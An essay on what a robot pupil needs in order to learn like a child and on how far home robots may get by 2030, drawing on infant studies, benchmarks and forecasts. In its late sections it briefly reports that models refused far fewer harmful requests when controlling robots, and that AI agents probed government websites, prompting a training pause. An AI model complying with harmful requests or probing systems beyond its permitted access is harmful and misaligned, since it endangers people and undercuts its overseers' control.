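Teachers leave most of a lesson unsaid. When the owner of a dishwashing robot holds up a porcelain cup and says "careful with these", she doesn't explain that cups fall when nothing holds them, or that "these" includes the matching cup in the cupboard. A two-year-old could fill in much of this. A robot that can't will be tiresome to teach, even if it never forgets a lesson.

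### What a child brings to a lesson

Infants understand some physics before they can talk. By three or four months, they expect a hidden object to still exist. Psychologists discovered this by timing how long babies looked at possible and impossible events, since babies tend to look longer at what surprises them.

Around her first birthday, a child also follows other people's gaze and pointing to the objects they mean. This makes joint attention possible, in which two people attend to the same object and both know they are doing so. When her father says "whisk", she can look where he is looking instead of guessing which object in the kitchen he means.

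In *Natural Pedagogy* (2009), the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely argue that infants treat eye contact, their own name and the sing-song voice adults use with babies as signs that someone is about to teach them something. In their view, infants then expect the lesson to be general, about cups and not just the cup in front of them. In an experiment that Csibra ran with Yoon and Johnson, nine-month-olds watched an adult either reach for an object or point it out to them. Those who saw her reach were more likely to notice afterwards if the object had moved, while those she had pointed it out to were more likely to notice if a different object had replaced it.

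Some psychologists doubt that the signals are special. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues found in 2014 that six-month-olds also followed an adult's gaze after she had caught their attention by shivering, which is not a teaching signal. An owner can easily get a robot's attention by saying its name, but it is harder for the robot to work out how widely the lesson applies.

Children also consider why a teacher does something. In *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002), an adult switched on a lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of 14-month-olds later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did, presumably because they saw that her hands were occupied. Later researchers have proposed simpler explanations, such as the blanket distracting the infants, but a good pupil needs to tell which of a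 teacher's actions are part of the method and which are due to the circumstances.

A child can also ask for help when they don't know something. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) hid a toy and asked 20-month-olds to point to where it was. Infants who had learnt that they could turn to a parent for help did so more often when they couldn't know where the toy was.

### Tests of sight and physical sense

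*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that handle pictures and text can solve visual puzzles that need little language. In its 388 questions, a model must follow a tangled line, find the piece that fits a gap, or count the blocks in a stack when some are hidden. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%.

Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, took a 20-question version of the test. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

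Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn shapes into words. A person sees that a piece fits, while a model describes each piece as having "a shoulder" or "a narrow neck" and loses the exact outline. When following tangled lines, models often switched to the wrong line at a crossing. Adults answered every block-counting question correctly, but no model got more than 20.5% right. A robot that unloads plates from a stack has a similar problem.

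These scores were out of date within months. ByteDance Seed reported 60.6% for its Seed2.0 model in early 2026. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published much higher figures for models that could also write and run Python programs, and ProPakistani reprinted the figures.

| Tested on BabyVision | Date | Could run programs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | January 2026 | No | 94.1% |
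| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2026 | No | 49.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | Yes | 81.2% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot's own model) | July 2026 | Yes | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Yes | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | Yes | 90.5% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because a program can enlarge or measure part of a picture, and the adults and children had no such help. But a robot could run programs too. The best models have probably caught up with six-year-olds on puzzles of this kind, so the January result no longer supports the claim that models see worse than small children.

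The robot may not see as well as the best model, however. π0.7 has only about five billion parameters, because it has to produce movements quickly. Among the Qwen models that Chen and colleagues tested, those with four and eight billion parameters scored 14.6% and 13.1%, and the one with 235 billion scored 22.2%. A robot can consult a larger model over the internet about which cup to pick up, but not about how to adjust its grip when the cup slips, because the answer would arrive too late.

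A single model's skill also varies from task to task. In *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Kimi K3*, Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, scored Kimi K3 at 46.0% for counting and GPT-5.6 Sol at 74.3%. An owner who had watched Kimi K3 solve a maze would expect it to count spoons correctly, despite its low counting score.

Physical sense needs a different kind of test, since a picture can't show whether a model expects a ball to bounce off a wall. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic computer-generated videos, each about ten seconds long, in sets of four. In two videos from one set, a rolling ball changes course when a brick blocks its path and rolls straight on when the path is clear, as it should. The other two swap the outcomes, so the ball passes through the brick or swerves around nothing. Because each path of the ball is possible in one setting and impossible in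 the other, a model can't succeed just by learning that swerving looks odd.

The videos test whether objects persist out of sight, keep their shape, move continuously and block one another. The researchers asked chatbots whether each video was plausible. For models that predict video, they borrowed the idea behind the infant experiments and measured surprise:

surprise = difference between what the model predicted and what the video showed

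One test of physical understanding checks whether a model predicts videos of possible events more accurately than videos of impossible ones. People judged 96.4% of the videos correctly. The best model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, where guessing would score 50%. An earlier V-JEPA model scored 98.3% on the first version of the test, which used much simpler scenes, but 53.8% on the new one.

These scores date from 2025 and may be out of date, given how quickly scores on BabyVision have risen. They also depend on memory as well as an understanding of physics, because something blocks the view in every scene and a model that handles only 16 to 32 frames at a time may forget the ball. A robot pupil needs both abilities, since one that forgets the cup behind the milk carton could knock it over.

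Robots may be able to learn some of this understanding from experience like a child's. *BabyVLM-V2* adapts the visual parts of an American test battery for infants into ten tests for models, covering spatial reasoning, memory and vocabulary. A small model trained from scratch on recordings centred on infants beat GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, on some of these tests. This is encouraging for the middle version, in which the robot can't start with knowledge from the internet, but the model only answered questions and had no body to control.

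### Stories about people and people in a room

Language models have done well on written questions about what people think. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave them stories in which somebody holds a false belief, for example because a bag is mislabeled. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to such stories could make an earlier model fail. For example, when the bag was transparent, the model still predicted that the person would believe the label.

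Newer models probably handle the transparent bag, but a robot in a kitchen also has to find the relevant facts itself. The story states that Anna left the room before Ben moved the cups. In a real kitchen, the robot would have to notice that Anna had gone, remember it while wiping the table, and connect it with her puzzled look when she opened the wrong cupboard ten minutes later. A perfect score on the stories would show that the robot could draw the right conclusion from the facts it was given, but not that it would notice those facts on its own.

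Robots have shown some ability to track people's beliefs under controlled conditions. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) describes a robot called Leonardo that kept a separate record of what each person had seen. A man saw which box his snack went into, left, and came back after someone had secretly swapped the contents. When he tried to open the wrong box, Leonardo helped him get the snack he wanted rather than what was in that box. The team had put reflective markers on the people and objects for cameras to follow, and had designed the record of beliefs by hand. The experiment therefore supports the idea that robots can track beliefs, but it doesn't test the difficult task of picking out what matters in an ordinary room.

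That kind of inference goes beyond copying. Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 could repeat a task after one short demonstration. But if an owner carries a cup with her elbow out because she has a phone in that hand, she doesn't want the robot to stick its elbow out too. The forehead experiment would be a good test for such robots. The teacher could do the same chore with a free hand and with a full one, and researchers could check whether the robot copied the awkward movement only when she had chosen it.

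A small error in reading a pointing gesture can lead a robot to the wrong object. If it misjudges the direction of an arm by 5 degrees, it will look 17 centimetres (2 m × tan 5°) from the right place at a distance of two metres. On a crowded shelf, that could be two cups away. Words can make up for much of this error. *Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to interpret a person's gesture together with the spoken request and a list of nearby objects. Saying "the blue one" with a rough wave of the hand may be enough when neither would be on its own. Across 36 test scenarios covering several kinds of gesture, the system found the right plan 81% of the time.

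### Lessons from untrained teachers

Children can teach a robot if the lesson is simple enough. Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues (2025), in *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, ran two experiments with 58 pupils at a British primary school. Some of the children taught French to a small humanoid robot, and others practised alone on a tablet. The robot began by guessing. It chose one of three answers, the child marked the answer right or wrong, and the software updated its estimate of how good that answer was:

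new estimate = old estimate + α × (mark − old estimate)

The mark is 1 for right and −1 for wrong, and α sets how fast the robot learns. If α is 0.5 and the estimate starts at 0, two "right" marks raise it to 0.5 and then 0.75. One mistaken "wrong" would then lower it to −0.125, below where it started. A smaller α would reduce the effect of a teacher's mistakes, but the robot would need more lessons.

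In a study by Tarakli and colleagues, several robots worked in the same classroom at once without a hidden operator. The children who taught a robot remembered more French than those who practised alone, and they changed how they taught as they went. The researchers wanted to help the children learn, so they needed a robot that made mistakes and improved visibly. That reason for making a robot a beginner doesn't apply to household robots.

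The lessons were also tiny, with five words in one game and six in the other, and three possible answers for each word. A robot learning where 30 kitchen items go by guessing among ten places for each would make an average of 4.5 wrong guesses per item, or 135 in total, even if it never repeated a mistake. The experiment shows that untrained people can give useful feedback, but it also supports Turing's point that a pupil needs language.

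### Asking when unsure

A robot that asks for help at the right moment can start with less understanding, because its teacher can fill the gaps. But it must first know when it is unsure. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to determine this for robots that use a language model to choose their next step. If such a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, it should ask which one, especially if one is metal.

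The method goes roughly as follows.

1. Engineers collect practice situations in which they know the right step.
2. In each one, the language model gives a probability to every option on a short list, and the engineers record the probability it gave to the right step.
3. They sort these numbers from highest to lowest and choose a cut-off. With 99 situations and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th number, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
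4. At work, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If only one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the robot is holding a dirty cup. The model gives 0.5 to the dishwasher, 0.4 to washing by hand and 0.1 to leaving the cup on the table. Two options reach the cut-off, so the robot asks whether the cup can go in the dishwasher.

If new situations resemble the practice ones, the right step will be among the options kept at least 90% of the time. A more careful owner might want 99%, but with 99 practice situations, the cut-off would then be the lowest number the model gave to any right answer. Almost every option might pass, and the robot would ask about everything. The engineers could fix this with a better model or more practice situations, but they can't collect those in every buyer's kitchen, and one family's odd rules may not resemble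 anything in the laboratory. The method also works only on whole steps, so it doesn't detect when a robot's grip is about to fail.

### Whether a body is all that is missing

On an optimistic reading of this evidence, the best models already have what a pupil needs except a body. They contain more information about porcelain than any child does, their scores on visual tests have risen very quickly, and they can discuss what a teacher might have meant. The spoken coaching of π0.7 supports this reading, because general training let the robot use advice about an appliance it had hardly encountered.

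On the other reading, the models' knowledge is patchy where a pupil needs it. A model may explain why glass breaks far better than a child can, but miss a glass near the edge of the table that the child would see. Its best answers come from large networks given time to compute, while a smaller network moves the robot's hand. Its knowledge of people comes mostly from stories in which a writer has already chosen the relevant facts.

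The first reading looks right about facts and increasingly right about puzzles. The second is more convincing about noticing things unprompted, partly because few of the tests measure it. A benchmark question directs the model's attention to the problem, as a patient teacher would. The gap therefore matters less when the teacher is willing to say what she needs, and more when, like the father with his arms full of presents, she expects the pupil to see it without being told.

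### A lesson about fragile cups

Suppose an owner has eight cups. Five are blue, three are porcelain, and some are both. She says the robot's name, points at two blue porcelain cups, and says "careful with these". Then she carries one to the top shelf with both hands. The robot has to decide whether the rule covers porcelain cups or blue ones.

If she chose the two cups to illustrate her rule, the choice itself is informative. There are three ways to pick two cups from three, and ten ways to pick two from five. She would therefore pick this pair one time in three if the rule were about porcelain, and one time in ten if it were about blue. If both rules seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that she means porcelain is now:

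(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/10) = 77%

If she had grabbed any two cups at random, the robot would learn nothing from her choice and the chance would stay at 50%. So it helps a pupil to recognise that somebody is teaching, as Csibra and Gergely say infants do. General knowledge helps even more. If the robot already thinks a rule about breakage is 19 times as likely to concern porcelain as colour, the chance rises to about 98%.

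| Moment in the lesson | What the robot needs | Support today |
|---|---|---|
| She says its name | To recognise that a lesson has begun | Good; poorer if she only looks at it |
| She points at two cups | To find the right ones on a crowded shelf | Fair, and better if she also describes them |
| She says "careful with these" | To see that the rule concerns porcelain | Good, because language models know what breaks |
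| She uses both hands | To tell whether this is part of the lesson | Uncertain; copying is ahead of understanding |
| The robot meets a clear plastic tumbler | To realise that it can't tell plastic from glass, and ask | Good in the laboratory, uncertain in a new home |
| It reaches past a milk carton | To remember the cup behind it | Uncertain; the 2025 tests were discouraging |
| It lifts a porcelain cup | To grip gently without letting it slip | Fair with cameras, better with touch |

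Knowledge from pictures may not be enough to tell what an object is made of. Stefik and Price retell a story about an early captioning system that described a bronze statue of a rider as a man riding a horse. A current model would probably identify the bronze, but a clear plastic tumbler can look just like glass in a photograph. A child finds out by picking it up or tapping it. A robot could do the same if it had suitable sensors and a reason to check, or it could ask someone.

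Most of the gaps in ability shown in the table needn't rule out the weak version, because the owner can make up for them by talking. She can say "the white-rimmed ones at the back" and "always use both hands", and mention the cup behind the milk, which makes the lesson a minute longer. In the middle version, the robot would have to learn nearly everything in the second column through play and care, starting with the fact that the hidden cup is still there. In the strong version, the owner isn't always there to explain. If a visitor leaves his own porcelain cup by the sink a year later, the robot should recognise without being told that the cup is fragile, that it isn't the family's, and that he may not have finished his tea.

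## How far robots are likely to get by 2030

A robot that overlooks the cup behind the milk carton today may find it easily in four years. What people can teach a robot by 2030 depends on how fast robots are improving, which is hard to measure, but some forecasts for 2030 are old enough to check.

### Earlier forecasts for 2030

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, expected robots to repeat the evolution of animal minds as computers became faster. His slide *2030* gives robots the competence of larger mammals in that year. He explained his reasoning in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008). Circuits in the human retina look for edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second in each. Moravec knew from his own work on robot vision that one such detection takes a computer about 100 instructions:

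1,000,000 regions × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as those circuits, so matching the whole brain should take about 75 trillion instructions per second, which he rounded up to 100 trillion. He made similar estimates for other animals.

| Level | Instructions per second | What Moravec expected | Late 2026 |
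|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard, by 2010 | 20 billion | Programmed chores, such as vacuuming and taking out the rubbish | Robots vacuum millions of homes, but rubbish is still a laboratory project |
| Mouse | 100 billion | Getting better at a job through reward and punishment | Robots do this in laboratories, with engineers' help |
| Monkey | 5 trillion | Imitating people and rehearsing tasks in a simulated world | Imitation works for short tasks; rehearsal is at an early stage |
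| Human, by 2040 | 100 trillion | Abstract reasoning | Language models do much of this without a body |

Computers became powerful enough sooner than Moravec predicted. A single high-end AI chip now performs roughly a thousand trillion simple operations a second, ten times his figure for the human brain, though these aren't quite the instructions he was counting. But machines have not gained abilities in the order he expected. A current language model could easily explain why there are candles on the dinner table, which was his example of monkey-level thinking, while robots are 16 years behind his schedule for taking out the rubbish.

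Moravec said it would count against his view if computers matched the brain and robots still lacked some animal skill. Researchers would then have to find out what brains have that computers don't. Doing chores might be such a skill, but a shortage of training data or of good hands could also explain the delay. Moravec thought adequate arms already existed and only the robot's brain was missing, which is nearly the opposite of Brooks's view.

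In 2016, a panel at Stanford University described life in a typical North American city in 2030. In *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) expected research on robot arms to become applicable in homes "perhaps around 2025" and robots to improve by pooling data from many homes. The date was a good guess for research, since Physical Intelligence's π0.5 was tidying unfamiliar homes in 2025, but few people could buy such a robot. The overview from AI100, the long-running Stanford study behind the panel, listed personal robots, self-driving trucks and flying vehicles among the likely sights of 2030.

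The panel's chair, Peter Stone, said in Robohub's *What artificial intelligence will look like in 2030* (2016) that specialised AI would become more common and more useful by 2030. He underestimated software, where general models have taken over many specialised jobs, but his prediction still describes most working robots quite well.

### What people have measured since 2023

To measure a trend, researchers need to give successive robots the same test, and few robotics tests have lasted long enough for that. In the HomeRobot challenge of 2023, simulated robots had to find a named object in an unfamiliar home and move it somewhere else. The leading team on the public leaderboard succeeded 2.8% of the time, according to *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report (Team KuzHum)* (2024). Robots have clearly improved since then, but the newer benchmarks use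 different tasks, so researchers can't compare that 2.8% with results from 2026 to measure how much.

The nearest thing to a record of progress over time comes from Table30, a set of 30 tasks on four types of physical robot. It is part of a testing project introduced in *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives an overall success rate of 45% for its model, compared with 37% for a rival, DM0. On one group of the tasks, π0 scored 7.5%, π0.5 scored 21.2% and the Qwen model scored 40%. Physical Intelligence released π0 in October 2024, so success on those tasks rose about fivefold in 20 months. This is encouraging, but it rests on three models, and the Qwen team chose which tasks to group together.

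Scores also depend heavily on what counts as success. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) found that on the physical tasks in *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with both real and simulated tests, π0.5 got 60% of the way through tasks on average but finished only 17% of them. An engineer might reasonably be pleased with 60%, but an owner will care more about how often the robot finishes the job.

Changing the robot can matter as much as changing the model. In *RoboColosseum* (2026), the best model averaged 82% on five tasks with a small, cheap arm, including stacking bowls and standing a bottle upright. With a larger Franka arm, the same model closed a laptop in 4% of its attempts, while a model that had done slightly worse with the small arm did so in 68%.

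The most useful evidence on robots in homes is a snapshot from February 2026. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots on 14 tasks, six of them household chores.

| Chore | Grade | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the laboratory | Commercial use on varied clothing |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the laboratory | Success at the first attempt |
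| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | One robot that could do the whole job |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits | Removing the bag from the bin and closing it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Care with leaves and floors, and unfamiliar plants |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Whole recipes, and learning new ones |

Laundry and tidying were the only tasks with good evidence that robots could do them in unfamiliar homes. After training on data from about 104 homes, π0.5 did almost as well in new homes as a comparison model that had been trained in them. Rivière and Denain wrote before π0.7 and GEN-1.5 appeared, so some of their grades may already be too low.

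Their cooking task resembles an exam for a robot pupil. It requires a robot that can make spaghetti bolognese to learn carbonara from fewer than ten demonstrations, using the pasta-making skills it already has. As of February, no robot had tried. GEN-1.5 has since copied short movements, such as opening a jar, after one demonstration, but this falls far short of using one recipe to learn another.

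Measurements of unaided work are also hard to compare. Rivière and Denain report that a robot from Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help. That is longer than the espresso robot's 13 hours, but folding napkins is simpler, so the longer run doesn't show that robots became more independent. *Habilis-β* (2026) uses a more standard method, in which a robot repeats a task, usually for an hour, while researchers count how often someone has to step in. If other laboratories used this method every year, researchers could plot a trend, although they would learn little from it about how robots would manage a day of mixed chores.

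Makers shipped over 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432%, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The two firms evidently define humanoids or shipments differently, but both found that shipments had grown about four- or fivefold.

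These numbers are better evidence of how many robots factories can build than of what the robots can do, because a robot that dances in a shopping centre counts as much as one that can load a dishwasher. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment, research and data collection as the main sources of demand over the next five years, so they haven't yet. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports that the shift has begun.

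### Why gains in software don't simply carry over

Progress on software tasks is much better documented. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In METR's original data, this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. By May 2026, the best model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements beyond that length unreliable.

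Even this trend has weak points. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and the growth rate changes somewhat with the choice of tasks. But robotics has nothing as good, and it is tempting to borrow the software trend. Suppose a robot can now do a ten-minute chore, and the length of chore it can manage grows like this for the next 48 months:

length in 2030 = 10 minutes × 2^(48 ÷ doubling time in months)

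If the length of job the robot can do doubles every seven months, it could do 19-hour jobs by the end of 2030. If that length doubles every 89 days, it could do jobs that take about 600 days without a break. Both doubling times are reasonable readings of the software data, but nobody has shown that either applies to robots.

Some software gains do carry over to robots, though. Researchers have used general language models to direct robots since at least 2023, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra began to outscore specially trained robot models on several simulated benchmarks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review by Grid Robotics, explains how a general model directs a robot. The model receives camera images, chooses a step, and either calls a ready-made skill such as grasping or sends a target position straight to the robot's controller. It then checks the result and either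 continues, retries or requests help. A separate, faster control system keeps the robot steady while the model computes its next step.

| Simulated benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Robot models trained for such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMME | 92.1% | 60.8% at best |
| RoboLab-120 | 74.8% | 51.0% at best |
| LADDER | 62.0% | 29.6% at best |
| RoboQuest | 23.2% | Almost never succeeded |
| RobotWorld | 19.0% | No figure |

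The improvement was also sudden. On simulated RoboDojo tasks, a model from the previous generation succeeded less than 1% of the time, while Astra reached 22% with the same controls, more than any of the 40 robot models on the public list. On another benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, *HexaShell* (2026) lists results of 94% or more for systems built around general models and 53% for the best vision-language-action model. *HexaShell* says that the systems ran on different sets of episodes, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that general models sometimes had written advice about the task that the other models lacked. General models are therefore probably ahead, but it is uncertain by how much.

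Much of it comes from simulators that pause the world while the model thinks, as many do and a real kitchen can't. Researchers tested eight models with and without these pauses on a benchmark called RT-Safe. Without the pauses, the models completed about as many tasks but collided with things 12 times as often, and the share of tasks they completed safely fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. In a different test, Astra passed 23 of 54 tasks with pauses and 17 without.

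The delays can be long. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a trial by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which leading models took about 30 minutes to do a task with a physical arm that a person does in 20 seconds. A programmer may not mind if an AI agent spends half an hour on a bug, because the bug won't change in the meantime, but a robot has only a moment to catch a glass rolling off the worktop.

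Software agents can also easily check their work by running a program and reading the error message, and they can undo mistakes by restoring an earlier version. A robot can't undo breaking a glass, and a kitchen has no built-in signal that a job is done. On RoboDojo, one system's average score fell from 83.2 to 63.5 when researchers stopped the software from revealing whether an attempt had succeeded. A robot pupil would usually lack that information too, unless its owner watched and judged every attempt.

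Thinking doesn't make up for poor control of a body either. On HumanCLAW, a test with simulated humanoids, the best model found its target in 65% of attempts but completed the task in only 17%, mostly because it lost track of its own body. Astra solved none of the 11 RobotWorld tasks that involved walking or similar movement. Good judgement may not carry over reliably from text to robots either. In one test, six leading models refused 72% of harmful requests when responding in text, but 18% when controlling a physical robot.

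Nobody seems to test the ability that matters most for education, which is doing what real users want from one session to the next. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* found no benchmark that scores physical robots on this, so no published number would show whether they are improving.

### What could speed robotics up

If AI systems can do robotics research, robotics might start to progress more like software. *RoboAuto* (2026) describes a system that searches for robot-control programs automatically. Across 83 simulated settings, its programs succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 66% for an earlier system called ASPIRE. The average rose most, from 20% to 77%, in the 28 settings where ASPIRE succeeded less than half the time.

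AI systems can also design robot bodies. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra designed small robots to cross ramps, gaps, bridges and ropes, and researchers built some of the designs. Several that failed in reality worked after the model used video of the failure to revise them. No design climbed the hardest ramp in reality, although two had done so in simulation. This is useful to engineers, but a machine that crosses a gap is much simpler than a hand that can hold a wet glass and keep working for ten years.

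Better simulators would let such systems do more of their work without a robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites evidence that success in simulation closely matches success in reality once engineers correct for differences in control and appearance. That evidence doesn't settle how well simulators handle touch, where Goldberg thinks they fail.

Investment also helps, and it is partly why training data is growing so quickly. Investors have reason to continue if sales keep rising. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's humanoid robot shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000.

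For the cheaper robots, ability is now a bigger obstacle than price. Rivière and Denain list $13,500 for Unitree's G1, $20,000 for 1X's Neo and $130,000 for Figure's latest humanoid. They think a large market would open at about $20,000 if a robot could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability.

However, the thinking may cost more than owners expect. Attempts at RoboQuest tasks with Astra cost $11.29 on average. At that rate, one chore a day would cost over $4,000 a year, though AI companies have often cut the price of a given ability quickly.

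### What could slow it down

According to Moravec, small companies that sold mobile robots to industry found that customers wanted six months without a serious problem. Customers routinely rejected machines that had worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. A manufacturer has time for about eight six-month trials in a row between now and the end of 2030. A faster AI researcher could suggest better changes between trials but couldn't shorten them.

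Parts wear out on a similar timescale. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn down. Such a robot would fail commercially even with an excellent mind. He also points to Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but most pavements still have no delivery robots. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repairs, human help and thin profits.

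Regulators could add further delays, as they did with driverless taxis. A few injuries in homes would probably be enough to make them do so, and the low refusal rate on physical robots is also a reason for concern.

AI companies may also slow down. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Robotics companies train their own, much smaller models, so a pause like this wouldn't stop them from collecting data or improving robot hands. But it would delay jumps like the one general models made on RoboDojo, from under 1% to 22%.

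### What forecasters expect

Company leaders give the earliest dates. Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expect robot butlers within a few years, and both sell products that depend on that happening. Holson, who also works for a robot company but has no humanoid to sell, thinks home robots will arrive in 2032 at the earliest. Brooks doubts that a robot able to get around almost any US home will be on sale in 2030, even at a high price.

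Other forecasts concern AI in general, and their definitions matter more than their dates. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when developers will announce the first general AI system, and its full criteria, in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, include a robotic task. Given written instructions and suitable robotic hardware, the system must assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari or something equivalent, and one demonstration is enough. It must also pass a demanding version of Turing's imitation game and show competence in many fields.

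In August 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from November 2027 to December 2041. By July 2026, the median was October 2032. Since the system has to meet every condition, forecasters should expect success with the model car no later than that, and possibly well before. This seems optimistic given Rivière and Denain's finding that robots could complete only fragments of IKEA furniture assembly. But a single success with a model car could come years before a robot does such tasks every day, and the question doesn't require the robot to learn anything lasting from its teacher.

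*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that its experts' median date for general AI is 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Its definition requires AI to beat nearly all professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so the forecast tells us very little about when robots could do physical work such as washing dishes. The AI Futures Project, a group known for early dates, isn't forecasting physical work either. Its April 2026 update estimates that METR's time horizon, a measure of AI performance on software tasks, doubles about every four months.

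Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI systems and robots could maintain themselves and expand without any people, which is a far more demanding milestone. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

The reason for their disagreement applies to household robots too. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are held back mainly by their minds, which are improving quickly, while Lee puts more weight on hands, durability and repairs. Astra's results partly support Cotra, since a better mind improved robots' scores with no change to their bodies. But the robots were simulated, so the results don't show how well real bodies would withstand wear.

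None of these forecasters was asked when an ordinary person would be able to teach a robot a chore and have the robot remember it. The closest independent estimates are the few that individual roboticists have made.

### Slow, middle and fast paths

If progress is slow, robots in 2030 will work well in warehouses and commercial laundries but remain rare in homes. Home robots will be able to fold laundry and tidy, but will rely on remote staff when something unusual happens. Laboratories will keep producing impressive demonstrations that take years to become products.

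In a middle scenario, thousands of households own a wheeled robot that can tidy up, fold most clothes and load a dishwasher, though it works slowly and sometimes fails. It accepts spoken instructions about where things go. Its physical skills improve a few times a year, when the manufacturer updates the model.

If progress is fast, general models will become quick and cheap enough to direct a robot in real time, and AI systems will help engineers solve the remaining problems with hands and touch. A robot could then learn a new chore from one or two demonstrations. If humanoid shipments doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, they would reach 800,000 in 2030, still far fewer than the 55 million cleaning robots from Brooks's old company.

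| What to watch by the end of 2028 | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores when the simulated world keeps moving | Far below scores with pauses | Gap narrows | Little or no gap |
| Independent tests in unfamiliar homes | Few, with frequent failures | About 90% on laundry and tidying | About 90% on most chores, including new ones |
| Unaided work on mixed chores | Hours | Days | Months |
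| Learning a recipe from under ten demonstrations | Not shown | Shown in a laboratory | Routine |
| Main buyers of humanoids | Laboratories and entertainers | Factories and warehouses | Factories and many households |

The middle path fits the evidence best. Robots already do the main chores it involves in laboratories and in some unfamiliar homes, and four years is enough time to make a few of them dependable, though not to make them cheap or common. The fast path requires several things to go right at once, including some that depend on motors and skin. The slow path is at least as likely as the fast one, because Starship and Waymo took a long time to expand after their machines worked.

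The gap between paused and moving simulations is the first place to look for an early warning. Researchers can measure it in days, without waiting for hardware to wear out. If it has nearly closed by the end of 2027, the fast path becomes much more plausible, and the robots' bodies will be the main remaining problem.
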